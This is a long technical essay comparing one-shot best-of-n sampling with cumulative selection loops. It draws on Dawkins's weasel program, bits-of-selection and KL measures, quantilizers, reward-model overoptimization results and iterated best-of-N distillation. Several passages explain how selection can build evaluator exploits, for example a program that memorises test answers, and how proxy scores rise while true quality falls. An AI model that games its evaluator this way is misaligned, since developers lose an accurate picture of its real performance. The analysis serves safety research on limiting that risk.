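# Cumulative Selection and One-Shot Sampling as Sources of Optimization Pressure

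## One-shot sampling and cumulative selection

Many procedures find a good result by producing several candidates, scoring each one and keeping the best. Plant breeders do this with seedlings, and employers do it with job applicants. Engineers now do it on a large scale with text and code from language models, which can give a different answer each time they run. Optimization pressure measures how strongly such a procedure pushes its results away from what would have turned up anyway. It depends on both the number of candidates and the way the procedure searches through them. In one-shot sampling, the procedure considers all the candidates at once. In cumulative selection, it works in rounds, each starting from the best of the previous round. The two methods can take the same amount of work and produce very different results.

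### Two ways to spend 5,000 candidates

Take a budget of 5,000 scored candidates. A candidate is one output, such as a text, a program or an organism, that someone can score and then keep or discard. One-shot sampling, or best-of-n, spends the whole budget in a single round:

1. Draw 5,000 candidates from the same source, each independently of the others.
2. Score all 5,000.
3. Keep the one with the highest score.

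Cumulative selection spends the same budget over many rounds, here 50 rounds of 100:

1. Draw 100 candidates from the source, score them and keep the best one (or the best few).
2. Make 100 new candidates by copying the survivor with changes.
3. Score the new candidates and keep the best.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the 50th round uses up the budget.

In the loop, candidates differ from one another (variation), the score determines which survive (selection), and the survivors pass their features on to their descendants (inheritance). Best-of-n has variation and selection but no inheritance, so an excellent twelfth draw does not make the thirteenth any better.

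Because of inheritance, the loop's final output has a lineage, the chain of survivors leading from the starting point to that output. In the example, the chain is 50 survivors long. The winner of a one-shot sample has no ancestors among the other 4,999 candidates.

### The weasel program

The standard demonstration of the difference comes from Richard Dawkins's *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). Dawkins calls the one-round procedure single-step selection. In his example, a monkey at a typewriter with 27 keys, the capital letters and a space bar, has to produce a 28-character line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL. A random try has a 1 in 27 chance of getting any given character right, and a 1 in 27^28 chance, or about 1 in 1.2 × 10^40, of getting them all right. Dawkins estimated that a computer generating random strings without pause would need about 10^30 years to produce the line.

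Dawkins then changed the program to start from one random string and copy it many times, with some chance of error in the copying. The program picks the copy that most resembles the target, however slight the resemblance, and that copy becomes the parent of the next generation. The first run was one letter short of the target at generation 40 and reached it at generation 43. Two more runs took 64 and 41 generations. The first run took about half an hour in BASIC, a slow language, and a version in Pascal took 11 seconds.

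Dawkins gave neither the number of copies per generation nor the error rate, so readers can't work out from the book how many strings those runs scored. Wesley Elsberry's *The "Weasel" Saga* describes a version with 250 copies per generation and a 1 in 27 chance that any character in a copy is replaced by a random one. In Elsberry's sample run, the best copy had 20 of the 28 characters right after 5,000 strings, and the target appeared in generation 41, after 10,250 strings. The best of 5,000 independent random strings would usually have 6 characters right. With 100 copies per generation for 50 generations, which is also 5,000 strings, the same copying rule would typically get about 25 right.

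Elsberry also shows where the gain comes from. Let C be the number of correct characters in the parent and μ the chance that a character changes in copying. The expected change in a copy is then

μ(28 − C)/27 − 26μC/27.

For a parent with 20 correct characters and μ = 1/27, this comes to about −0.7. The average copy is worse than its parent because it has many correct characters to lose and few wrong ones to fix. The program still makes progress because a few of the 250 copies are better and selection discards the rest. Setting μ = 1 turns the weasel program into one-shot sampling with no other change to the code, because every character in every copy is random again and the expected number of correct characters falls to about one, whatever the parent looked like.

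Dawkins calls the program misleading in that it compares every copy with a target phrase the programmer wrote in advance. Natural selection has no such distant goal and works only on survival and reproduction in the present.

A second simplification, which matters at least as much when applying the lesson to other searches, is that every partial match earns credit. A copy with one more correct letter scores higher no matter which letter it is, so an improvement is always one change away. A combination lock gives no partial credit, since it stays shut even when 27 of its 28 dials are correct. A word game in Rudy Arthur's *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) falls between these two cases. Turning HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time takes four changes if any string is allowed in between. If every intermediate step must be an English word, one route is HEAD, HEAL, TEAL, TELL, TALL, TAIL,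 which takes five changes, and other pairs of words may have no route at all.

Arthur calculates the difference for a variant of Dawkins's weasel program with 23 letters, no spaces, an alphabet of 26 and one try per second. Random search needs about 10^25 years. A search that locks each correct letter in place needs about ten minutes if it has to find the letters in a fixed order, and by Arthur's formula about a minute and a half if it can find them in any order. Dawkins's description mentions no lock, but copies that lose a correct letter tend not to be selected. Even the fixed-order search is vastly faster than random search, provided that there is some path of rewarded steps to follow.

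The program's third omission is any difference between the measure and the goal. It scores strings by their resemblance to the phrase, which is exactly what its author wanted, so no string can score well and still be the wrong answer.

### What the selection explains

The philosopher Elliott Sober argued in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) that natural selection can explain which traits spread in a population, but not why a given individual has the traits it has. Witteveen (2019), in *Natural Selection and Contrastive Explanation*, illustrates the idea with a woman, Rose, who chooses only blue-eyed partners. Her preference explains why all her partners have blue eyes, but not why Thom, her current partner, has them, because he had blue eyes before she met him.

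In papers from 1988 onward, Karen Neander objected that natural selection, unlike Rose, acts over generations, and that its effects on parents influence which offspring come into existence. She held that selection could explain an individual's traits if it was cumulative and acted on compound traits (those with several parts). She also read Sober as treating selection as a sieve with no creative role. Helgeson (2015), in *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions*, agrees that the sieve picture is wrong but does not find it in Sober's reasoning.

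Sober's 1995 reply gives an example in which organism 1 survives and produces organism 3, which has trait b. Had selection gone the other way, organism 2 would have survived and produced organism 4, which has trait B. Selection explains why organism 3 exists instead of organism 4, but not why organism 3 has b instead of B, since organism 3 does not exist in the other history. The dispute then depends on what counts as the same individual across the two histories, and Helgeson argues that both sides need to answer that question. Witteveen sides with Sober and notes that later discussion found that the argument does not depend on Neander's condition that selection be cumulative.

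Both camps agree that selection never edits a candidate, and this is the useful point for defining terms. Like Thom, the winner of a best-of-5,000 sample had all its features before anyone scored it. The same is true of each candidate in a loop, but the candidates in round 11 are copies of whatever the loop selected in round 10. Neander's lottery example shows how much this helps. A ticket has seven numbers from 1 to 30, so there are about 22 billion possible tickets. A player who may keep each correct number and redraw the others can expect to win within some tens of draws. Cumulative selection therefore affects what the process produces next, which is compatible with Sober's view.

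### Without populations or reproduction

Dawkins left open whether cumulative selection needs a reproducing population, as the terms "parents" and "offspring" suggest. He said only that the results of one sieving must in some way feed into the next. Taken literally, that wording would include a stack of increasingly fine sieves, which sorts gravel repeatedly but creates nothing new.

Arthur's account is more precise. A system undergoes cumulative selection if it has variation (its features vary randomly over time), differential persistence (some states last longer than others) and memory (each state lasts about as long as the states just before it). In a breeding population, these reduce to the biologist Richard Lewontin's well-known conditions for natural selection, with memory corresponding to heredity. Random search meets the first two conditions but lacks memory, so it isn't cumulative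 selection, the same conclusion reached for best-of-n above. The stack of sieves lacks variation because nothing new enters after the gravel goes in. Drawing 5,000 candidates once and putting them through 50 successive tests also lacks variation, because the winner was in the pool from the start.

A single lottery ticket satisfies all three conditions if the player can erase the wrong numbers and write new ones, even though there is no population and nothing reproduces. Arthur concludes that reproduction is just one way to carry features forward.

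A large population also does not make up for a lack of memory. With a 26-letter alphabet, a billion random tries can be expected to find a target of about 6 letters, and a billion searchers with a billion tries each can be expected to find one of about 12. In Arthur's simulations, random search can outperform cumulative search when the target is short and the number of tickets per round is large, but cumulative search always does better on longer targets.

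Arthur's conditions are broad, perhaps broader than some biologists would like, since they also cover planets and neural networks. That breadth is an advantage in a definition that has to cover software. The important question is whether features of the survivor reach the next candidates, by whatever route.

### Three loops built on language models

In program evolution, a language model alters candidate computer programs. *EvoMaestro* (2026) describes the usual process, in which the system picks one or more parents from a database of scored programs, the model edits or combines them, and an evaluator runs and scores the new program, which then joins the database. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works this way, as does OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on it. Selection is probabilistic. In OpenEvolve, according to *Learning to Solve and Optimize by Evolving Code* (2026), programs with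 higher scores are more likely to guide later rounds. New programs inherit from their parents because the model reads the parents' code in its prompt before writing. The model stays the same throughout, and *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) contrasts AlphaEvolve with TTT-Discover, which adapts the model to the problem. Two things complicate a comparison with the weasel. The model's edits are deliberate, unlike random copying errors. A count of scored candidates can also miss part of the search. Most of these systems produce each candidate with a single request to the model, but in *AgenticEvolve* (2026) an agent runs its own experiments between formal evaluations.

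In self-refinement, a model writes an answer, criticises it, and writes a new version with the old answer and the criticism in view. Each round usually produces one candidate, so the lineage is the list of drafts. Inheritance is strong because most of a draft tends to survive into the next. If each draft automatically replaces the previous one, nothing removes a revision that made the answer worse, so the procedure is not cumulative selection in the sense used here. It becomes cumulative selection when a score, from the model or from outside, decides whether the new draft replaces the old one, as with Arthur's single ticket. LLaMEA, a system that evolves whole search algorithms, similarly makes one altered copy of a parent program and uses performance to decide which to keep.

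In repeated training on selected outputs, designers sample many outputs, keep the ones that score best, train the model to produce more like them, and then sample from the trained model. The features of the selected outputs carry over through the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so those outputs don't have to appear in any later prompt. Training changes which candidates the model tends to produce, and it may do so even for questions that weren't used in the selection. Arthur treats ordinary gradient descent, the small repeated adjustments by which networks learn, as cumulative selection, so a single training run would already contain many rounds. For comparisons with best-of-n, it is more practical to count one pass of sampling, selecting and training as one round.

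### The score, the goal and the starting point

Suppose a post office wants a program that reads handwritten postcodes, and a language model writes the candidates. The true objective is that the program reads tomorrow's mail correctly. Nobody can measure that today, so as a proxy score the engineers count how many of 200 test images each candidate reads correctly. The reference distribution is the distribution of programs the model would write if asked once, with no selection. Some would be decent, many would be mediocre, and a few would not run.

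The winner of a best-of-5,000 sample is still a draw from the reference distribution, just a lucky one. A loop's output need not be anything like a draw from it. In the weasel case, a random string does as well as Elsberry's 20 correct characters about once in 2 × 10^22 tries. That is about 74 bits of selection, where each bit stands for one halving of the odds, against roughly 12 bits for the best of 5,000. (KL divergence, the other common measure, compares whole distributions of outputs instead of single results.)

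Suppose a program can raise its count by storing the answers to the test images. Such a program is an exploit, a candidate that scores well through a flaw in the evaluator and not by doing the task. A program that stores all 200 answers may be so rare in the reference distribution that 5,000 draws never produce it. But each stored answer adds a point to the score. If the prompt reports which images the parent misread, as some of these systems do with errors, each round can add another answer. Selection can then build the exploit gradually, as it did Dawkins's phrase, because every partial match earns credit. The proxy score would climb toward 200 while accuracy on tomorrow's mail stalled or got worse, which is overoptimization.

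This is presumably why *ThetaEvolve* (2025), which describes another program evolution system, makes designing an "unhackable" evaluator by hand the first step for any new task, though people may not always succeed.

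## How hard a single round selects, and when that starts to hurt

A flawed evaluator can still be good enough if selection is weak. In a single round of best-of-n, the n candidates are independent draws from one reference distribution, so an engineer can mostly calculate how strong the selection is. Several of the figures below depend only on n.

### Where the survivor ranks

A candidate's quantile u is the share of the reference distribution that scores below it on the proxy. If no two candidates tie, a single draw's quantile is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws falls below a given u only when all n do, which happens with probability u^n, so its quantile averages n/(n + 1), or about 0.99 for the best of 100. This average is also its win rate, the chance that it outscores one fresh draw, because the fresh draw is the best of all n + 1 with probability 1/(n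 + 1). Even so, the best of 100 lands in the top 1% only 63% of the time (1 − 0.99^100).

Converting a rank into a score requires knowing the shape of the score distribution. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 10 draws averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 averages 2.51, the best of 1,000 averages 3.24, and the best of 1,000,000 averages 4.86. A tenfold increase from 10 candidates to 100 gains almost one standard deviation, while a thousandfold increase from 1,000 to 1,000,000 gains 1.6.

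Figures for normally distributed scores can be far too high or too low for other distributions. With uniformly distributed scores, no candidate can be more than 1.73 standard deviations above the mean, however many there are. Exponentially distributed scores have an upper tail that thins out more slowly than a normal one, and the best of a million averages 13.4 standard deviations above the mean. A proxy score with a few exploits far above everything else behaves more like the exponential case, so a large n can raise the best proxy score much more than it would with normal scores, though the gain may be only in the proxy.

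### Bits of selection

Measuring selection in bits requires only a ranking of outcomes. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed finding the probability of doing at least as well without optimization, then taking the base-2 logarithm of one over that probability. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of achieving the second-best of eight equally likely outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the probability is 1 in 4, which gives 2 bits.

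The number of bits for the survivor of a one-shot sample is −log₂(1 − u), which averages about log₂ n + 0.8 when the number of candidates, n, is large. Doubling n therefore adds about one bit on average.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that the measure ignores the number of trials. Another commenter gave a good answer by separating power, which an observer can see in the result, from effort, which depends on how the searcher works. In best-of-n, effort limits power, because the expected yield from n draws is only about log₂ n bits. A loop can get more bits from the same number of candidates. The weasel program got 74 bits from 5,000 candidates, while a single best-of-5,000 round would yield about 12.

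The measure has two further weaknesses. It uses only the order of outcomes, so a narrow win and a huge one count the same if they are equally rare. The 2023 post describes several ways to include the size of the win, but no satisfactory one. The measure also depends on the starting distribution. The weasel phrase is worth about 133 bits against random typing but far fewer against a source that already produces English. One reader of the 2023 post argued that choosing the default distribution is basically the whole problem. This objection is weaker for a language model, because anyone can sample the reference distribution directly.

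### KL divergence, and why ties shrink it

The KL divergence of the survivors from the reference distribution is the average of ln(p/q) over survivors, where p is an output's probability of being the survivor and q is its probability of being a single draw. It is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

For best-of-n without ties, that ratio depends only on the survivor's quantile. The survivor lies below u with probability u^n, so its density at u is n·u^(n−1), while a single draw has density 1 everywhere. Therefore

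KL = average of ln(n·u^(n−1)) = ln n + (n − 1) × average of ln u.

The average of ln u over survivors is ∫ n·u^(n−1)·ln u du, taken from 0 to 1, which equals −1/n. So

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This is zero when n = 1 and close to ln n − 1 when n is large. The table compares the measures, assuming no ties and, for the third column, normally distributed scores.

| Candidates n | Survivor's average quantile | Average score, in standard deviations | Average bits of selection | KL divergence, in nats |
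|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.909 | 1.54 | 4.2 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 2.51 | 7.5 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 3.24 | 10.8 | 5.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999999 | 4.86 | 20.8 | 12.82 |

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proved that the KL formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. In its example, a source outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and 1 scores higher. The best of n draws is 0 only if every draw is 0, so it is 1 with probability 1 − 1/2^n. This probability approaches 1 as n grows, so the KL divergence can't exceed ln 2, about 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.40 for n = 10, where the true value is 0.685, and 5.91 for n = 1,000, where the true value is still under 0.7.

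The formula overshoots because it treats every extra draw as a chance of something better, but here most extra draws repeat an output already in the sample. It also overshoots when different outputs share a score. Suppose programs are scored only on whether they pass a test suite, and 1 in 20 passes. Drawing more programs makes it more likely that at least one passes but does not select among the passing ones, so the KL divergence levels off at ln 20, or about 3 nats.

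Beirami and colleagues also show that if no single output has probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. This bound is usually small enough to make the formula safe for long free-form answers, but often not for short answers or multiple-choice questions. For the doubtful cases, they offer an estimator that never exceeds the formula. It uses the selected output's probability under the reference distribution, which a language model can calculate.

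### What one round can do to a rare outcome

For safety, the average shift matters less than the chance of selecting a rare, bad output. Best-of-n can select an output only if at least one of the n draws produces it, so an output with probability p in the reference distribution is selected with probability at most n × p.

Beirami and colleagues' formula for the survivor's distribution gives the same bound. If a is the probability that one draw scores no higher than a given output, and b is the probability that it scores strictly lower, the output survives with probability a^n − b^n. This equals a − b, the output's original probability, times a sum of n terms that are each at most 1, so selection multiplies the original probability by at most n.

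The bound makes no assumption about the evaluator. If 1 in 10 million of the programs the post office's model writes is an exploit, then the highest-scoring of 5,000 is an exploit at most about 1 time in 2,000, even if the evaluator gives exploits the top score every time. Similarly, for any measure of harm that is never negative, the expected harm from the program selected out of n is at most n times the expected harm from a single draw.

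A limit on KL divergence gives much weaker protection. Best-of-100 shifts the output distribution by 3.62 nats. Another distribution with the same KL divergence can raise the probability of an exploit from one in a billion to about one in five, while best-of-100 can raise it to at most one in 10 million. The other distribution concentrates nearly all of its shift on that single output, whereas best-of-100 spreads its shift over the whole upper end of the ranking.

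Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, use a standard inequality to limit how far selection can move the average of the true objective, given the KL divergence. If the objective ranges from 0 to R, its average can't move by more than R × √(KL/2). Once the KL divergence passes 2 nats, this limit exceeds R and rules nothing out. Best-of-n reaches 2 nats at around 19 candidates.

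### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed a selection rule around a cap like the n-fold one that best-of-n has by accident. Her quantilizer takes a base distribution of actions, such as those a human might take, ranks them by expected utility, and picks one at random from the top fraction q of the distribution. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a 0.1-quantilizer, which chooses from the top 10%, is guaranteed an expected cost of no more than 10 times that of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer no more than 100 times.

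A quantilizer gives every action either probability zero or its probability under the base distribution divided by q, so no action or harm becomes more than 1/q times as likely. This guarantee is useful when the designers know little about which actions are harmful but trust that the base distribution rarely produces them.

Among all rules with the same cap, the quantilizer also achieves the highest expected utility. *When to use quantilization* (2019) explains that if no action may become more than t times as likely, the best rule makes the top-ranked actions t times as likely and drops the rest. Best-of-n raises only the very top of the ranking by close to n, and the middle by much less. With a cap of 100 and normally distributed scores, the quantilizer's average score is 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.51 for best-of-100. Its KL divergence is also higher, at 4.61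 nats compared with 3.62.

An engineer with 5,000 candidates can use the same idea without knowing the whole distribution, by picking at random from the top 50 instead of keeping the best one. Each draw then has at most a 1 in 50 chance of selection, even if it scores perfectly, so selection can make a rare outcome at most 100 times more likely (5,000/50) instead of 5,000 times. If scores are normally distributed, the expected score falls by about one standard deviation, from roughly 3.7 above the mean to 2.7. Whether that is a good trade depends on how confident the engineer is that the extra standard deviation reflects real quality.

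Quantilizers inherit all the faults of their base distribution. If harmful actions are common in that distribution, capping them at 100 times their usual rate gives little protection. MIRI also notes that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

### Overoptimization against a learned score

The bounds so far limit how much harm selection can do with any evaluator, but they don't show when an imperfect evaluator starts to mislead. The classic measurement of that point is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which studied reward models. These models learn from human comparisons to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and developers use their output as a proxy score when training language models.

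Collecting enough fresh human judgments to plot a curve would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans and treated its "gold" score as the true objective. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on comparisons that the gold model had labelled. They optimized against each proxy using best-of-n and, separately, reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In both cases they tracked the gold score as the proxy score rose.

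The gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β·ln d)

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method and each proxy, and the score of the starting model is zero. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If the peak came at 2 nats, for instance, about 19 candidates, the gain would be gone at 8 nats, or about 8,100 candidates. The second curve falls back more slowly, reaching zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

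A curve with two free constants can fit many kinds of data, so the best-of-n curve's performance on new data deserves more weight than its original fit. Gao and colleagues chose the curve's form from data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and only then ran an experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The curve predicted the new results well, but the researchers found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score.

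They interpret the two constants as two different failures. Part of a proxy's score is noise, so selection favors lucky noise as well as real quality. If the true objective and the noise are independent, normal and equally variable, exactly half of any gain in proxy score is real. Noise of that kind slows the gain in the true objective but never reverses it. They attribute the β term, which produces the fall, mainly to candidates unlike anything in the proxy's training data. A reward model trained on data where longer answers do better may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

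Larger proxies had a steadily smaller β, so they withstood more selection. More training data also helped, though below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. The size of the language model under selection had little effect on where the gold score peaked. A 6-billion-parameter model started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from selection, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

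Gao and colleagues concluded that KL works well for measuring optimization pressure within one method but shouldn't be used to compare different methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n to get the same improvement, and also to do the same damage. Best-of-n searches close to the starting model, and its KL grows with ln n. Reinforcement learning changes the model at every step, starting from the previous step's model, and its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that KL comes from changes to the model that have nothing to do with the score. Plotting gold score against proxy score made the two methods look much more alike, though reinforcement learning started out worse and then peaked somewhat higher.

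They also tried adding a KL penalty during reinforcement learning. At a given KL, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, and it had the same effect as stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning curve to methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model to exploit. It used win rates judged by GPT-4 as a stand-in for the true objective, and the curve fitted them with half the error of a quadratic in KL.

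These results come from GPT-3-era models and a simulated human. Gao and colleagues expected the gold model to miss some of the ways human labels differ from what people want. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and cautioned that the curves might no longer hold once models could. Today's models are far more capable, so it is safer to rely on the shape of the curves than on their constants.

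### Finding the turning point

Gao's curves come from fitting. It is possible to say something about the shape of the curve without fitting anything. Let r(u) be the average true objective of candidates at proxy quantile u. The expected true objective of the best of n is

f(n) = ∫ r(u)·n·u^(n−1) du,

again from 0 to 1. Treat n as a number that can vary smoothly. HedgeTune, a 2025 algorithm for choosing n, rests on a theorem that f can change direction at most once, so that either more selection always moves the true objective the same way or there is exactly one turning point, which its designers call the hacking threshold.

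The theorem has three assumptions. First, increasing n must shift survivors steadily up the proxy ranking. This holds for best-of-n because the density for a larger n divided by the density for a smaller n always increases with u. Second, the derivative of the log-density with respect to n must increase with u. For best-of-n this derivative is 1/n + ln u, so it does. Third, the true objective must be bounded, though it can have any shape.

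The theorem is false when stated that broadly. Suppose the true objective is 1 for candidates between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the proxy ranking, 1 again in the top 0.1%, and 0 elsewhere. This objective is bounded, and f equals 0.9^n − 0.5^n + 1 − 0.999^n. It rises from 0.40 for a single draw to 0.61 at n = 3, falls to about 0.05 near n = 45, and climbs again to 0.99 at n = 5,000. An evaluator could behave like this if it gave high scores to mediocre tricks but its very highest scores to answers that really were good.

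The proof goes wrong by applying a result about one fixed function to a function that changes with n. A narrower version does hold. Rewriting the slope of f as

f′(n) = ∫ r′(u)·(−ln u)·u^n du

shows that it is a weighted sum of the slopes of r, with the weight moving toward higher quantiles as n grows. It follows, by the same fixed-function result, that f can't change direction more often than r does. If the true objective has at most one turning point along the proxy ranking, the theorem stands.

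The four possible shapes then mirror those of r:

- If the true objective rises all the way up the ranking, more candidates always help.
- If it rises and then falls, f rises and then falls, which is overoptimization.
- If it falls and then rises, f dips before it recovers.
- If it falls all the way, every extra draw hurts.

The mirroring covers values of n between 0 and 1, which don't correspond to any real sampling. If the true objective peaks low in the ranking, the turning point of f may come before n = 1, and an engineer would only see f decline.

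To find the threshold, HedgeTune needs a calibration set of candidates with both a proxy score and a true score. It converts the proxy scores to quantiles and searches for the n at which

∫ r(u)·(1 + n·ln u)·u^(n−1) du = 0,

the point where the slope of f is zero. Then it rounds n to a whole number. The search uses ordinary root-finding and doesn't need access to the language model, only the pairs of scores.

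For example, suppose r(u) = u − 0.5·u^50. The true objective then rises with the proxy for most of the ranking, peaks near the 94th percentile and drops steeply. The slope of f is 1/(n + 1)² − 25/(n + 50)², which is zero at n = 11.25.

| Candidates n | Survivor's average proxy quantile | Average true objective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.490 |
| 11 | 0.917 | 0.827 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.657 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.523 |

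At a thousand candidates, nearly all of the gain over a single unselected draw has gone, while the proxy score looks better than ever.

The method's weak point is the calibration set, because the threshold depends on how the true objective behaves at the top of the ranking, where there are few candidates. A calibration set of 500 will usually contain no more than one candidate from the top 0.1%, so in the example with two rises HedgeTune could choose n = 3 with no sign that n = 5,000 is much better. Choosing too large an n is a worse error. If an exploit is too rare to appear in the calibration set, the algorithm may find no turning point and recommend a large n. The method also requires true scores, perhaps from an expensive judge that is too slow to use on every candidate.

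### Choosing less sharply

Besides lowering n, soft best-of-n is another way to weaken selection. It draws n candidates and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(β × proxy score). At β = 0 the proxy score has no influence, and as β grows the procedure approaches ordinary best-of-n.

If proxy scores run from 0 to R, Aminian and colleagues show that the KL divergence from the reference distribution is at most

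ln( N / (1 + (N − 1)·e^(−βR)) ).

For very large β, this bound becomes ln N, slightly looser than the bound of Beirami and colleagues. For moderate β, it is much smaller. With N = 100 and βR = 2, it is 1.94 nats instead of 4.61, and at that βR it never exceeds 2, however many candidates the procedure draws. The fraction inside the logarithm also caps how much more likely any single output can become, so here a rare exploit becomes at most 7 times as likely instead of 100 times.

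Aminian and colleagues then ask when smoothing does better on the true objective. If the proxy equals the true objective, ordinary best-of-n is preferable. If the proxy has errors, selecting sharply takes more advantage of good candidates but also favors those the proxy overrates, and some intermediate β can be better. Their proof compares upper bounds on each method's loss, so it shows that smoothing can have a better guarantee, but not that it always gives a better result.

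They also ran an experiment in which a 1-billion-parameter language model answered prompts from a safety dataset and a language-model judge supplied the true objective. When the proxy was a strong reward model, there was little damage for smoothing to repair. When it was a weak one, ordinary best-of-n got worse at large N, and smoothing reduced the damage. HedgeTune can also choose β. The right value is the one at which higher proxy scores within a batch no longer go with higher true scores, on average across batches, when each candidate is weighted by its chance of selection.

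### What the bounds assume about rounds

The n-fold bound and the KL formula both assume n independent draws from one fixed source. Splitting the draws into stages makes no difference by itself, since the best of ten group winners, each the best of ten, is the best of 100. But if the selected outputs alter the source, both results apply to the next round only relative to the altered source, whose outputs may have had almost no probability under the original one. HedgeTune's threshold has the same limit, because its quantiles describe the source that produced the calibration set.

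Taylor's guarantee covers a single decision, and MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions in which each choice affects the next situation, and shows how to compute the resulting policy efficiently. It assumes that the costs in different rounds are independent, which would plausibly be false for an exploit that builds up over several rounds.

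Gao and colleagues are unusual in treating repetition explicitly. Their reinforcement learning runs already took many steps, but the proxy stayed the same throughout. In practice, developers often collect new human comparisons and train a new reward model from time to time. If k such refreshes divide a total distance d into equal stretches, and if α and β stay constant and the distances add up, the final gold score is

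d(α − β·ln d + β·ln k),

which is higher than with a single fixed proxy by β·d·ln k. Refreshing the proxy repairs only the losses in the β term, because each new reward model still has its own noise. Gao and colleagues didn't test the formula, and they expected it to fail once k became large enough.

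## How selection adds up over many rounds

The single-round bounds don't apply to a loop in which the survivors change the source of later candidates. For one kind of loop, though, there is an exact formula for the combined effect of all the rounds.

### Best-of-N applied to its own winners

The formula applies to an ideal form of repeated training on selected outputs. After each round of best-of-10, for example, the developer trains the model until a single draw from it has the same distribution as the winners, then uses the trained model for the next round. Iterative BOND, a training method from Google DeepMind, works on this principle. BOND stands for best-of-N distillation, and distilling a procedure means training a model to produce the procedure's outputs directly, with less computation. According to *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026), one round of distillation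 makes the model only as good as best-of-N of the original, so further improvement takes more rounds. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) observe in *BOND* that M such rounds are equivalent to a single round of best-of-N^M on the original model.

The quantile argument for one round also covers repeated rounds. The best of 10 draws falls below quantile u with probability u^10. A second-round winner falls below u only if all ten candidates in that round do. Each candidate is distributed like a first-round winner, so the probability is (u^10)^10 = u^100. After M rounds of best-of-N, the probability is u^(N^M).

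With N = 10 and M = 6, each final output comes from six sets of ten draws, or 60 in all. The table compares this with drawing 60 candidates at once, assuming normally distributed scores without ties.

| Procedure | Equivalent one-shot sample | Average score, in standard deviations | KL divergence from the original source, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 draws at once | 60 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| Six refitted rounds of 10 | 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 12.8 |

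Repeated selection also raises the limit on how much more likely a rare outcome can become. Sixty draws at once can make an exploit at most 60 times as likely, while six rounds of selection with refitting can make it up to a million times as likely.

Monitoring such a loop one round at a time can underestimate how far the source has moved from the original, as the KL column shows. Each round moves the source 1.4 nats from the previous one, and six of those steps sum to 8.4 nats, yet the final source is 12.8 nats from the original. The sum falls short because KL divergence is an average over the current source's outputs. The first round's log ratio averages 1.4 over first-round winners. The final winners come almost entirely from the top of the ranking, where every round multiplied an output's probability by nearly the full factor of 10, so their total log ratio is close to 6 × ln 10, or 13.8.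 In general, the KL divergence after M rounds is M ln N − 1 + 1/N^M, so each round after the first adds nearly ln N.

One-shot sampling can't produce large shifts with a practical number of draws. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) uses the fact that best-of-n never moves the output distribution by more than ln n nats. Shifting an answer of 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) by 0.1 nats per token takes 50 nats in total, and so at least e^50 draws, about 5 × 10^21. Best-of-10 with perfect refitting would reach the same shift in 23 rounds.

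### What the refit has to supply

The identity ignores the computation that refitting requires and assumes that the refitted model matches the distribution of winners exactly, which it does not in practice. To learn that distribution, a developer needs winners for many prompts, so the 60 draws behind each output are only a small part of the total computation. The refitted model must also give the right probability to outputs better than any it was trained on. If the developer stored the winners and resampled from them, later rounds would produce no new outputs.

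How well the developer fits the distribution of winners matters a lot. Suppose the developer replaces the true distribution with a normal curve that has the same mean and spread. Winners of best-of-10 have a standard deviation of 0.59, so the second round gains only 0.90 original standard deviations, against 1.54 for the first, and the third gains 0.53. After six rounds the average is 3.6 instead of 4.9, because the true distribution has a longer upper tail than the normal curve, and later winners would have come from that tail.

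Another approach still applies best-of-N when the model is used, but trains the model to produce good candidates for it. *An Energy-Based Perspective* reports that a model trained this way learns to mix its best responses with more diverse ones, increasingly so as N grows. Diversity helps because best-of-N gains little from choosing among near-copies of one good answer.

### What happened when researchers iterated

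Sessa and colleagues preferred many small rounds to one large one for practical reasons. Developers don't know in advance which N is large enough to help but small enough to avoid overoptimization. Best-of-N sampling with a large N also takes a lot of compute, and it makes errors in the estimated quantiles matter more, because the target distribution depends on the quantile raised to the power N − 1.

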